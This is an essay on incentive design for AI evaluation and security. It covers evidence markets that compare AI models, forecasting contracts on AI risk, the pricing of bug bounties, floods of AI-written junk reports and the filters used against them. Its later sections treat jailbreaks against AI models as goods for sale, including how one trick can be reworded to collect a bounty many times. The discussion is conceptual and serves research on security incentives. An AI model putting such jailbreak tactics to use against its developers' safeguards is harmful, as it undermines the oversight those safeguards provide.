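Both methods are weak because they compare opinions only with other opinions. In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), traders can report a probability, submit evidence, or do both. The paper's main example is a market on which AI model is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer. The market closes after collecting a set number of questions and runs every model on them. It then draws the winner at random, with each model's chance proportional to exp(*θ*/*τ*), where *θ* is the share of questions it got right and *τ* controls how random the draw is.

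The payment rule is a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) whose liquidity parameter, *b*, shrinks as good evidence comes in. A trader who submits questions without changing the market's probability can't lose money. If her questions reduce *b* from $1,000 to $990, she makes about $7 when the market gives each of two models a 50% chance of winning, but expects to make only about 56 cents when it is already 99% sure of the winner. The rule therefore pays most for evidence when the market is least sure which model will win.

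The random draw is meant to stop traders from hiding unfavourable evidence. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and another 50%. With *τ* at 0.1, the better model wins the draw 73% of the time, and a trader who holds 5% of the questions might shift that chance by up to 25 percentage points by withholding some of them. Raising *τ* to 1 cuts the limit to 2.5 points, but the better model then wins only 52.5% of the time. So a few traders who hold many questions, whom the researchers call whales, can force the organiser to settle the bets almost by coin toss. If one of them secretly spreads 25% of the questions over five accounts, the limit rises from 2.5 to 12.5 points. The organiser can still compare the models by their raw scores, which she may care about more than the bets.

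The honesty result covers traders who withhold evidence, but not those who invent it. An AI judge screens each submission for errors, duplicates and irrelevance. Traders can stake money to challenge a ruling, but the same judge reconsiders it, and the researchers accept that the judge remains a single point of failure. The researchers also assume that traders already have their evidence and pay nothing for it. A lab that bet on its own model could write thousands of valid questions on subjects where that model does well, and the judge would have no obvious reason to reject them.

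Evidence markets suit questions such as which of two models refuses dangerous requests more often, because anyone can rerun the test. They can't settle whether AI will cause human extinction, because no set of test questions answers that.

### Questions that settle sooner

A sponsor can instead ask about something that will happen soon and seems related to the risk, such as a count of AI incidents or a model reaching a benchmark score. Traders can collect their winnings and don't have to wait decades. But the price gives the probability of the proxy, and the reader must supply the link to the risk:

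risk = P(proxy) × risk if it happens + (1 − P(proxy)) × risk if it does not

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if models pass a benchmark threshold rises from 70 to 90 cents. A reader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 6% if models pass and 4% if they don't should raise her estimate from 5.4% to 5.8%. A reader who puts those risks at 20% and 2% should go from 14.6% to 18.2%. The two can accept the same price and still disagree about how high the risk is and how much the benchmark result should change it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring to judge how informative such questions are, which would at least show whether good forecasters agree on how the benchmark result bears on the risk.

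Incident counts track AI risk less closely than benchmarks do. A rise from 10 to 20 incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, or only that twice as many people are using it. An early accident might also lower the long-term risk by frightening companies into adopting better safeguards. A contract on incidents per million users would solve the first problem, provided that someone outside the labs publishes the number of users.

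*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* sets four tests for a workable contract: people must be able to check the answer, the data must remain available in the same form, traders must not be able to influence the result, and enough traders must care about the question. "AI will cause 1,000 deaths" fails the first test because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. "A named database will list 1,000 deaths involving AI" passes that test, but it counts deaths recorded as involving AI rather than deaths AI caused.

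The Sentinel essay proposes tying such forecasts to action. A donor might promise $100 million for emergency work once a trusted forecast of a $1 billion AI cyberattack reaches 5%, without having to believe in the threat beforehand. But the promise gives the likely recipients a reason to push the forecast up. Even in an LMSR market whose sponsor risks $1 million, someone who moved the price from an accurate 2% to 5% would expect to lose only about $17,500. The donor could require the price to stay above 5% for a month, to give other traders time to correct a manipulated price.

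Vague wording creates another kind of insider. Suppose a contract pays $1 if there is a "major AI incident" this year. The chance is 5% if the referee counts only deaths and 60% if he also counts large financial losses. Traders who think the two readings equally likely will price the contract at 32.5 cents. A friend of the referee who knows he will count financial losses can expect to make 27.5 cents on each contract bought at that price, without knowing anything about AI. In an LMSR market with *b* at $1,000, the friend would expect to take about $159 from the sponsor by moving the price to 60 cents.

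Disputes over settlement often begin with wording like this, and even a careful drafter can't foresee every case. To pay her $159 to people who know something about accidents, the sponsor can have the referee rule on a dozen invented incidents before trading opens and answer later questions in public, so that all traders learn each interpretation at the same time.

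## What to pay for a flaw when the finder knows its value

A company that posts a bounty can usually check a flaw soon after someone reports it, so it has fewer disputes over settlement than a market does. Setting the price is harder, because the company has to announce it before knowing what anyone has found, while the finder already knows and may have other offers.

Suppose three people each know of a different flaw in a company's software. Other buyers would pay $5,000 for the first, $20,000 for the second and $100,000 for the third, which gives access to every customer's account. If the company offers $25,000 for any flaw, it buys the first two for $50,000, twice what their finders could have got elsewhere, and the third goes to another buyer. As in Akerlof's used-car market, a single price keeps out the most valuable goods, which here are the flaws the company most needs to fix.

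Offering $100,000 for any flaw would bring in all three for $300,000. A severity table, which lists a price for each class of flaw, would bring them in for $125,000 if its prices just matched the outside offers. The company can use such a table because it reads the report before paying, whereas Akerlof's car buyers pay before they learn the car's quality.

Outside offers can be far higher than bounties. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that offered up to $3 million in 2024 for a way into Google's Chrome browser. According to TechRadar, Google now pays up to $250,000 for a full attack on Chrome, plus a bonus of about the same size for defeating one particular defence. But the broker wants a reliable attack that nobody else has, whereas a bounty program usually needs only enough evidence to fix the flaw.

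### Finders who won't sell to anyone else

Many finders would never deal with a broker or a criminal, and some care more about reputation than money. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, use a model in which an expert decides how hard to search by weighing:

expected gain = chance the flaw exists × chance of reporting it first × (bounty + value of the reputation) − cost of searching

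Suppose half of all finders report whatever they find to the company, regardless of other offers. At $25,000 per flaw, the company has an even chance of getting the third, dangerous flaw. Raising the price of every flaw to $100,000 would guarantee that it gets this flaw, but would also raise the average bill from $62,500 to $300,000. That increase works out to $475,000 for each extra dangerous flaw, since the company would have got half of them anyway. Raising the price only for the top class would cost $175,000 for each extra dangerous flaw.

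Honest finders also make it riskier to buy a flaw from anyone else. If three people independently find the third flaw, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of them reports it, and the other copies become worthless once the company repairs it. Greedy finders can create the same risk, because someone who has traded a flaw on the black market can also collect the bounty if the company accepts anonymous reports (Ozment, 2004, *Bug Auctions*).

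If outside offers mattered a lot, companies whose flaws are easy to turn into money should receive fewer reports. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, has suggested that this happens, because stolen social media logins sell for little and bank accounts are worth more. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, tested this on data from the bounty platform HackerOne. Financial, retail and healthcare companies received fewer valid reports than others, but the differences were not statistically significant.

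### Showing the flaw without giving it away

A finder who wants a good price has to convince the buyer that the flaw is real, and the most convincing proof is the flaw itself. Even a hint can reveal it. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, gives the example of a seller who mentions that a flaw affects every version of a program after 3.21a. The buyer can then compare the first affected version with the one before it and find the flaw without paying.

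Miller, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, described two of his attempts to sell. In 2006 he offered government agencies an attack on a common Linux program. One offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that he suspected he had asked too little, but only if the attack worked on a particular version of Linux. He had to hand it over for testing. After two weeks without an answer, he published a hash of the attack, a short code computed from the file. The hash could later prove that he had the attack first without revealing its contents, but it couldn't make the buyer pay. He eventually accepted $50,000.

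The following year, Miller helped an acquaintance sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. Offers started at $5,000, and the price had been settled at $12,000 when he learned that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, 24 days after the acquaintance found it.

A company with a bounty program has a reputation to protect, since finders will stop reporting flaws if it takes their work without paying. Ozment would add a trusted third party to check each report, rank its severity and pay the finder from money the company deposits in advance. This would stop the company from falsely claiming that it already knew about the flaw. The third party knows the software less well than the company, so finders would have to include a working demonstration.

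A severity table lets finders see the price before they reveal anything. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the one Google adopted in July 2024. On Google's most sensitive sites, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on its servers earns up to $101,010, and one that lets an attacker run code only in a user's browser earns up to $20,000. Google's reviewers decide which class a report belongs to and how much of the maximum to pay, so the finder still has to trust them.

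A finder who sells a flaw still knows it and could sell it again before the company has a repair ready. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attackers use the flaw in the meantime. Holding back $10,000 of a $25,000 bounty deters anyone whose second buyer would pay less than $10,000. However, an honest finder also loses the $10,000 if an attacker discovers the flaw independently and uses it.

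### When waiting pays

Most programs pay only for the first valid report of a flaw. If the price is fixed, a finder gains nothing by waiting and risks losing everything to someone else, so he reports at once. If the price is rising, he compares the increase with the risk. A day's wait pays off as long as:

daily increase > daily chance that someone else reports it × current reward

Suppose the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 a day, and the chance that someone else reports the flaw is 0.5% a day. The finder should wait until the reward reaches $200, which takes 100 days. If the daily chance is 1% or more, he should report immediately.

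A single large increase in the reward tempts people to hold back a flaw even when the risk of losing it is high. Google's top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Someone who held a top-tier flaw and knew the increase was coming would have gained on average by waiting unless the chance of losing the flaw first was above 69%. A contest that opens on launch day has a similar effect. If the ordinary bounty is $20,000 and the contest will pay $50,000, a finder gains on average by saving a flaw if he has more than a 40% chance of still being first. That chance may be lower than he thinks, because anyone else who saved the same flaw will submit it in the same few minutes.

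Customers remain exposed to a flaw while its finder waits for a higher price, so a company that announces a generous contest well in advance may make its product less safe until the contest opens. Companies can avoid this delay by raising prices without notice, or by promising the new price to anyone who reported a flaw in the previous three months.

### Duplicate reports

When a bounty goes only to the first finder, everyone else who finds the same flaw works for nothing. If four people find a flaw and each is equally likely to be first, a $20,000 bounty is worth $5,000 on average to each of them, before the cost of searching. Adding searchers therefore makes the bounty less attractive to each one. Oyama and colleagues cite evidence that when more people took up bug hunting during the Covid pandemic, duplicate reports increased disproportionately.

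Sridhar and Ng note that slow repairs make duplicates more likely, because others can still find a flaw until the company fixes it. If a new person finds it every month on average, a three-month repair leads to an average of three unpaid reports. Paying for duplicates would be fairer, but a finder could then pass his report to a friend and collect twice.

The company can use duplicate reports to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one group of testers finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the groups worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The testers have found 25, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws.

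### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program by up to 200%, after hardly changing them since 2013. Wang and colleagues, a team that includes Google researchers, compared the number of bugs that outsiders reported in the 18 months before the increase with the number in the six months after it. They counted only distinct security flaws that Google's reviewers had confirmed. They give a total of 957, from 487 researchers, although their monthly averages add up to about 927. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programs, covering abuse and open-source software, whose posted rewards had stayed about the same.

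The main program received 35.4 bugs a month before the increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of about 37%. The comparison programs received 11% more bugs, a rise that was not statistically significant.

The evidence that higher rewards caused the overall rise is weaker. Fitting separate trends before and after July gives an estimated jump of ten bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. Google also launched a separate program for its Cloud products that October, with its own publicity. Without the Cloud bugs, the total didn't rise, though a large grant in December may have drawn top researchers away from ordinary reporting.

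The effect on valuable bugs was clearer. Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid, so an elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
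| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit (an exceptionally good report) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 (the most sensitive targets) | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The Tier 0 result is the closest the study comes to showing cause and effect, since the jump in July was statistically significant. But it rests on about six bugs before the increase and 20 after. The published reward table also had no Tier 0 column until July, so reviewers may have sorted later bugs differently. And if any researchers heard about the increase in advance, they may have held back some of the 20 bugs until it took effect.

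Both veterans and newcomers contributed. Researchers who had reported to the program before the increase found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before, while the share of bugs from less sensitive Tier 2 targets fell by half. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group was unusually productive, and most of them had not come from other Google programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs by chance and report them whatever the reward, while a few professionals choose the programs that pay best.

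The total kept growing until at least September 2025, when the data end, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs became rarer later that year. By then, AI tools had spread and other companies had raised their rewards, so the later figures are weak evidence about the effect of Google's increase.

Sridhar and Ng found a median elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 in more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne bounty programs between 2014 and 2020. They had no data on severity, so the fair comparison is with Google's 0.21 for all bugs, not the much higher Tier 0 figure. Both studies found that higher rewards bring in few extra bugs overall. If the Tier 0 result holds, a company that looks only at its total number of reports could wrongly conclude that money makes little difference.

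Google's averages also allow a rough estimate of what the improvement cost. Its monthly spending on these bugs rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole change, each extra bug cost about $11,500, or almost $50,000 if we count only the three extra Tier 0 bugs a month. These costs include the higher rewards Google paid for bugs it would have received anyway.

### Rising bounties as a measure of security

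Customers can't easily tell which of two products is more secure. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed comparing their cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. If a company offers $20,000 for every new flaw, fixes those it receives and then gets no more, it can claim that its product costs at least $20,000 to break. If it can buy a flaw in a rival's product for $5,000, that product costs at most $5,000 to break.

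A fixed offer of $20,000 overpays for easy flaws, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. In the version Ozment describes, the reward then returns to its starting level and rises again. Ozment recognised this as a reverse auction, in which the buyer raises the price until a seller accepts. Competition limits how long finders can wait for a higher reward. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) adds that a rising reward compensates finders as the remaining bugs become harder to find.

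The measure fails in the opening example. After the company fixes the first two flaws, nobody claims its $25,000 bounty, but the third flaw still exists and may have cost its finder only $1,000 to discover. The unclaimed bounty shows at most that nobody is willing to sell the company a flaw for $25,000, and it shows that only if enough people had access to the product, trusted the company to pay, and looked for flaws.

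Both sides can also cheat. An engineer could plant a flaw and share the reward with an outside friend. The company could have someone report a flaw it already knew about to bring a large reward back down. Ozment thinks the damage to its reputation would usually deter a company from doing this.

Ozment considers the auction most useful before release, when a company wants people to test its product in many settings. After release, new customers use the product in ways the testers never tried, and a promise to pay $20,000 for each flaw they find could become expensive. The repairs might also make the product look less secure than an untested rival product.

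### What cheap AI discovery does to prices

AI has made it much cheaper to find possible flaws. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with finding 271 bugs for a single version of Firefox in spring 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity.

A suspected flaw isn't worth much until someone has confirmed it. In a simplified version of Pesoli and colleagues' formula:

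cost per real flaw = (cost of generating a report + cost of checking it) / share of reports that are real

Suppose an AI system produces reports for $2 each, an engineer spends $50 checking each one, and 5% describe real flaws. Each real flaw then costs an average of $1,040 to find and confirm. Making the reports free would save only $40 per real flaw, but raising the share that describe real flaws to 10% would halve the cost. When flaws become cheap to find, an unchecked report therefore loses more value than a confirmed flaw with a working demonstration and a repair.

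In spring 2026, Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and cut standard payments for Chrome flaws, according to SecurityWeek. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes this as a shift towards serious flaws that AI has trouble finding. Despite the cuts, Google expected to pay more in total than the $17.1 million it paid in 2025. By October, it had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program because of a surge in automated submissions, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, raised its top security bounty to $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

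AI could also lower the price of dangerous flaws by shortening the time they stay secret. *What Is a Bug Worth* (Ellis, 2026) argues that a flaw's value depends on who is buying it and how long it will keep working. Suppose the third flaw in the opening example is worth $1,000 a day to an attacker who expects to use it for 100 days. If AI tools would lead someone else to find and report it within 20 days, its value to the attacker falls from $100,000 to $20,000, and the company's $25,000 bounty becomes the best offer. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a model built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that paying for better discovery tools reduces attackers' stock of secret flaws more efficiently than relying on price alone.

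The most valuable attacks don't seem to have become cheaper so far. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, published by the security vendor AISLE, cites the long rise in top prices as evidence that AI has made only the easier flaws abundant. The rise is weak evidence about AI's effect, because much of it came before AI was good at finding flaws, and Pesoli and colleagues link it to better defences. A better test would be whether brokers cut their offers for products that companies now scan heavily with AI.

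### How jailbreaks differ as goods for sale

A jailbreak is even harder to demonstrate without giving it away than an ordinary software bug. Miller could test his attack on his own computer, but someone who attacks a model on a company's servers sends the company every attempt. If the company keeps and searches its records, it may find the jailbreak before they agree on a price. A published table of rewards therefore matters more to someone with a jailbreak than to someone with a software bug.

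The same arrangement lowers the resale value. The company can change its filters for all users at once, while a software repair protects only customers who install it. A buyer can't count on the jailbreak working next week. This doesn't apply to a model that people can download and run themselves, because the developer can't change the copies they already have.

Duplicate jailbreaks are also harder to judge than duplicate software bugs. Two reports of a software bug usually concern the same faulty code, and one repair fixes both. Two jailbreaks may use different words for the same trick, or similar words that work for different reasons, and a filter that stops one may miss the other. A company that pays only the first finder has to decide how different a second jailbreak must be to earn a bounty. If its definition of a duplicate is too broad, people won't report useful variations, and if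 it is too narrow, one person can reword a single trick and collect the bounty many times.

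## Filtering low-quality bounty reports

Since most bounty programs don't charge for bad reports, a person can reword one jailbreak a hundred times and submit every version. Suppose a program pays a bounty *B* for a valid report, and a report takes *c* dollars' worth of effort and has a chance *q* of being valid. The program may also take a deposit *D*, which the sender loses if reviewers reject the report. The sender's expected gain is:

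*qB* − (1 − *q*) *D* − *c*

Submitting therefore pays if:

*q* > (*c* + *D*) / (*B* + *D*)

With a $1,000 bounty, $5 of effort and no deposit, it pays to submit any report with more than a 0.5% chance of being valid. A $50 deposit, forfeited if the report is invalid, raises the threshold to 5.2%.

Suppose someone spends $1,000 to have a chatbot write 200 reports, each with a 1% chance of being valid. He expects to earn two $1,000 bounties, for a profit of $1,000. If each report takes $50 of an engineer's time to check, the company pays $10,000 in wages to find two flaws. With the $50 deposit on each report, the sender would expect to lose $8,900 and wouldn't bother.

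A deposit also keeps working as AI makes reports cheaper to write. If the cost of writing a report falls from $5 to 10 cents, the threshold drops to 0.01% without a deposit, but only to 4.8% with one. The company could instead reach the 5.2% threshold by cutting the bounty to about $95, but it would then offer little to people who have found serious flaws.

### When reviewers reject valid reports

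Reviewers make mistakes, and these hurt careful researchers most. If reviewers wrongly reject a share *w* of valid reports, the threshold becomes:

*q* > (*c* + *D*) / ((1 − *w*)(*B* + *D*))

Suppose an honest researcher needs $600 worth of time to investigate and document a flaw. With a $50 deposit and perfect reviewers, he goes ahead if he is at least 62% sure of ending up with a valid report. If reviewers wrongly reject one valid report in five, he has to be 77% sure. If they reject more than 38% of valid reports, he loses money on average even when he is certain. In a program without deposits, rejecting 38% of valid reports raises the chatbot user's threshold only from 0.5% to 0.8%. Junk reports can therefore drive out good ones if their volume makes reviewers tired and careless.

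Having an AI model check reports first only partly solves the problem. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542. In the test set, GPT-5 caught 28% of the invalid reports and rejected 9% of the valid ones. If a program receives 1,000 reports and 150 are valid, a filter like this would remove about 234 invalid reports and 13 valid ones, leaving 753 for people to read. A much smaller model trained on past decisions did better, catching 43% of invalid reports and rejecting 4% of valid ones. Newer models may do better still. The test also counted some true but harmless findings as invalid, and a model can't easily recognise those without knowing what the company cares about.

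### The flood of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented flood of low-quality reports hit curl, a free data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations. In 2025 its maintainers received security reports at more than twice the rate of earlier years, and many were AI-written junk. They closed the bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes them as saying that it gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

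Other programs had similar trouble. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for many companies, reported in March 2026 that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying for reports in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. It still credits people who send valid reports. The database company Turso ended its program in May, complaining that its engineers spent hours on reports that took their senders perhaps a minute, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry*.

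The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used free software, paused on March 27 for a different reason. HackerOne's notice said that the balance between finding flaws and repairing them had shifted. The program had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, but only for flaws that a project's maintainers had already confirmed and fixed. Most junk would therefore have failed before reaching it, and a better junk filter would not have restored the balance.

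Some low-quality reports come from people who don't want the bounty. Bugcrowd traced some of the accounts submitting them to security firms that were apparently using its reviewers' verdicts to train their own AI systems. If a verdict is worth $10 to such a firm and a report costs $5 to produce, the firm gains $5 from each report, even one it knows is worthless. A $50 deposit would stop the firm from submitting these reports, but ending the bounty wouldn't.

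### More and better reports without a bounty

When curl stopped paying, the reports at first became scarce. A few weeks later they were more numerous than ever, and better.

| Period in 2026 | Bounty | Where people sent reports | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yes | HackerOne | Many reports, much junk |
| February | No | GitHub | Far fewer reports, some junk |
| March and April | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate, little junk |

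In April, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. He added that almost every report involved AI.

Curl's experience does not establish that ending the bounty reduced low-quality reports, because other things changed at the same time. The February drop coincided with the move to GitHub, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, thought the move might partly explain it. The later improvement coincided with better AI tools. Asked on social media what curl had done to raise the quality, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, and it is unlikely that all those projects had just ended a bounty. A fairer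 test would compare curl with a similar project that kept paying over the same months.

The episode shows that a famous project can get serious reports for free. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. In October it fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including its first high-severity flaw since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Finding a flaw in curl earns public credit, which may be worth more than a small bounty. A less famous program can't count on that, and Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that lower rewards would put off some skilled professionals.

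Good reports can also overwhelm a small team. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026). The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the break possibly their best decision in a long while. They expected a backlog to arrive in August, but only seven reports came in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, August 8, 2026). Nobody knows whether attackers found anything in the meantime. Since October 26, curl has asked people to post less serious flaws publicly so that outsiders can help check and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

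### Filters and the people they exclude

A proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration of the flaw, is harder to fake than a written description because a reviewer can run it. GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it describes potential harm from a flaw without demonstrating it. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants most flaws reproduced on a private test network. These rules exclude people who can spot a flaw but not exploit it, though fewer than before because AI has made demonstrations much easier to produce.

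Requiring a demonstration still excludes people who would have to break the law to provide one. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. A demonstration also doesn't show that a flaw matters. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with code to reproduce them. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

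Deposits exclude people who have little money or can't easily make online payments. Cantina, a bounty platform, gives examples of $10 and $100 deposits. It returns the deposit if a report is valid or fails for an ordinary reason, such as covering the wrong product, and keeps it if the report is low-effort or AI-generated. Honest researchers therefore usually get their deposits back, but the deterrent to spammers is weaker. If reviewers treat only half of a spammer's rejected reports as low-effort, he needs a 2.9% chance of acceptance to break even with a $50 deposit, compared with 5.2% if he lost the deposit on every rejected report. Read literally, the rule also penalises careful researchers who use AI.

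A platform that keeps the deposits on rejected reports gains a little from each rejection. The Ethereum Foundation avoids this by requiring each sender to destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency, so nobody profits from a rejection. But the sender loses the money even if the report is valid.

Track-record scores reward people whose earlier reports were good. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum of 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's score, after more than 30 reports arrived in a month. The project, which maintains software for running web applications, at first let newcomers send a few reports. From February 19 it blocked them on HackerOne and told them to contact its security team through a chat group instead. A score works like a deposit because an established researcher has a reputation to lose. Minimum scores are hardest on newcomers, who have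 not yet built a reputation. They would turn away a first-time reporter such as a biologist who notices one dangerous flaw in an AI model.

Scores can also reinforce themselves. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar reports that had received different verdicts, and found that researchers with better reputations tended to get the favourable verdict. Newcomers may therefore be wrongly rejected more often, and each rejection can lower the score that determines whether they may submit again.

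Capping newcomers' reports is gentler than blocking them. On HackerOne, people who don't meet a program's minimum score can get up to four initial submissions, and GitHub (2026) relies on this allowance to keep its program open to them. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, allows newcomers one report a day until they earn a payment. The man with 200 chatbot reports would expect to make only $20 from four, so he would stop if a new account cost more than that. But a four-report cap also means that a newcomer who has found five real flaws has to hold one back.

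Caps and bans work only if people can't keep opening new accounts. HackerOne's *ID Verification* requires everyone to prove their identity before submitting to programs that pay, but not to unpaid programs. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* asks for a government document and a live selfie. These checks exclude people who need to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants to report a flaw that her company is hiding. They also don't stop a spammer from borrowing a friend's identity, as bettors do when bookmakers limit their stakes.

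### The race between researchers and attackers

When a filter deters honest researchers, it leaves more flaws for attackers to find. Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang modelled the contest between researchers and attackers in *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (2024). In their model, a company first chooses when to release its software and what bounties to offer. Expert researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search for serious flaws, while less skilled researchers look for minor ones. Only the first to find a serious flaw benefits, because the company repairs it after either a report or an attack.

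If each expert puts in effort *α* and each attacker puts in effort *μ*, a given expert's chance of finding a flaw first is:

(*s* − 1) *α* / (*s* [(*n* − 1) *α* + *mμ*]), where *s* = *n* + *m*

The bracket is the total effort of that expert's rivals. If everyone searches equally hard, each expert's chance of winning is 1 in *s*. Experts weigh this chance of a bounty and a better reputation against the cost of searching, and attackers weigh their chance of stealing money against the cost of their own search. A higher bounty makes experts search harder, so they win more races against attackers. In the model, a company earns more with a well-priced bounty program than with none.

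Oyama and colleagues added a participation cost that filters impose on each researcher, such as the time needed to build a demonstration, and a triage cost that the company pays in proportion to the researchers' total effort. Researchers leave until those who remain can cover the participation cost. Attackers don't bear this cost because they never submit reports.

In the main calibration there are ten attackers, an attack costs the company 30 units, and the bounty stays at 20.46. The units are arbitrary. Stricter rules raise the participation cost from 0.128 to 0.175, with these results:

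| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Experts' total search effort | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Serious flaws that attackers find first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected damage from attacks | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Total cost before triage | 13.1 | 14.3 |

The rules therefore cost the company 1.18 units before any savings on triage. They leave the company better off only if triage costs more than 0.211 per unit of search effort. At that threshold, the company would have been spending about 44 cents on triage per dollar of bounties before the rules were introduced. Oyama and colleagues found a positive threshold under all 14 sets of assumptions they tried.

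The threshold rises with the damage from an attack, from 0.118 at 10 units to 0.849 at 100. At 100 units, the new rules drive out every researcher, and they look worthwhile only because triage had become more expensive than having no program at all.

The harm is easy to overlook because a platform that tracks its researchers' success rates would see an improvement. Each remaining expert faces fewer rivals, so the chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

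### Companies that adjust their bounties

In the main calibration, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the filters. If it gets too many reports, it can lower the bounty until some researchers leave, which also reduces what it pays out. A filter makes the researchers the company wants to keep more expensive to attract. When triage costs 0.20 per unit of effort, the company's best response to the stricter rules is to raise the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7. This keeps 42% of the experts, but total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

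If researchers would take part even without pay, a filter may be the only way to reduce the number of reports, because the company can't cut a bounty below zero. This resembles curl's position since February. However, the model assumes that the number of reports depends on how hard people search, which is no longer true now that AI lets one person produce hundreds of reports with little effort.

The model's main weakness is that it includes no junk reports. Every report costs the same to check, and filters reduce reports only by driving out experts, so the model omits the benefit filters are meant to provide. It probably also overstates the danger from attackers, who win most races in the main calibration but exploit only a few percent of published flaws in practice. When Oyama and colleagues assumed that attackers win 5% to 50% of races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. Researchers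 and attackers may also look for different flaws, in which case losing a researcher helps attackers less.

A company can still use the model's logic to check a new filter against its own records. The filter has helped if:

savings on triage and bounties > cost of an attack × fall in valid serious reports

Suppose a filter saves $60,000 a year and the company receives two fewer valid reports of serious flaws. If an attack costs $25,000, the filter has paid for itself even if attackers find both flaws. If an attack costs $500,000, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may find neither. Waiting to see whether attacks increase would take too long, because in the main calibration a company would need to observe about 112 attacks to detect the rise, compared with about 13 reports to detect the fall in reporting.

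## Jailbreak bounties: terms, results and what an unclaimed prize shows

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google avoid most junk jailbreak reports by excluding jailbreaks from their main public bounty programs. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks in separate programs that people have to apply to join, while Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products.

### What the three companies pay for

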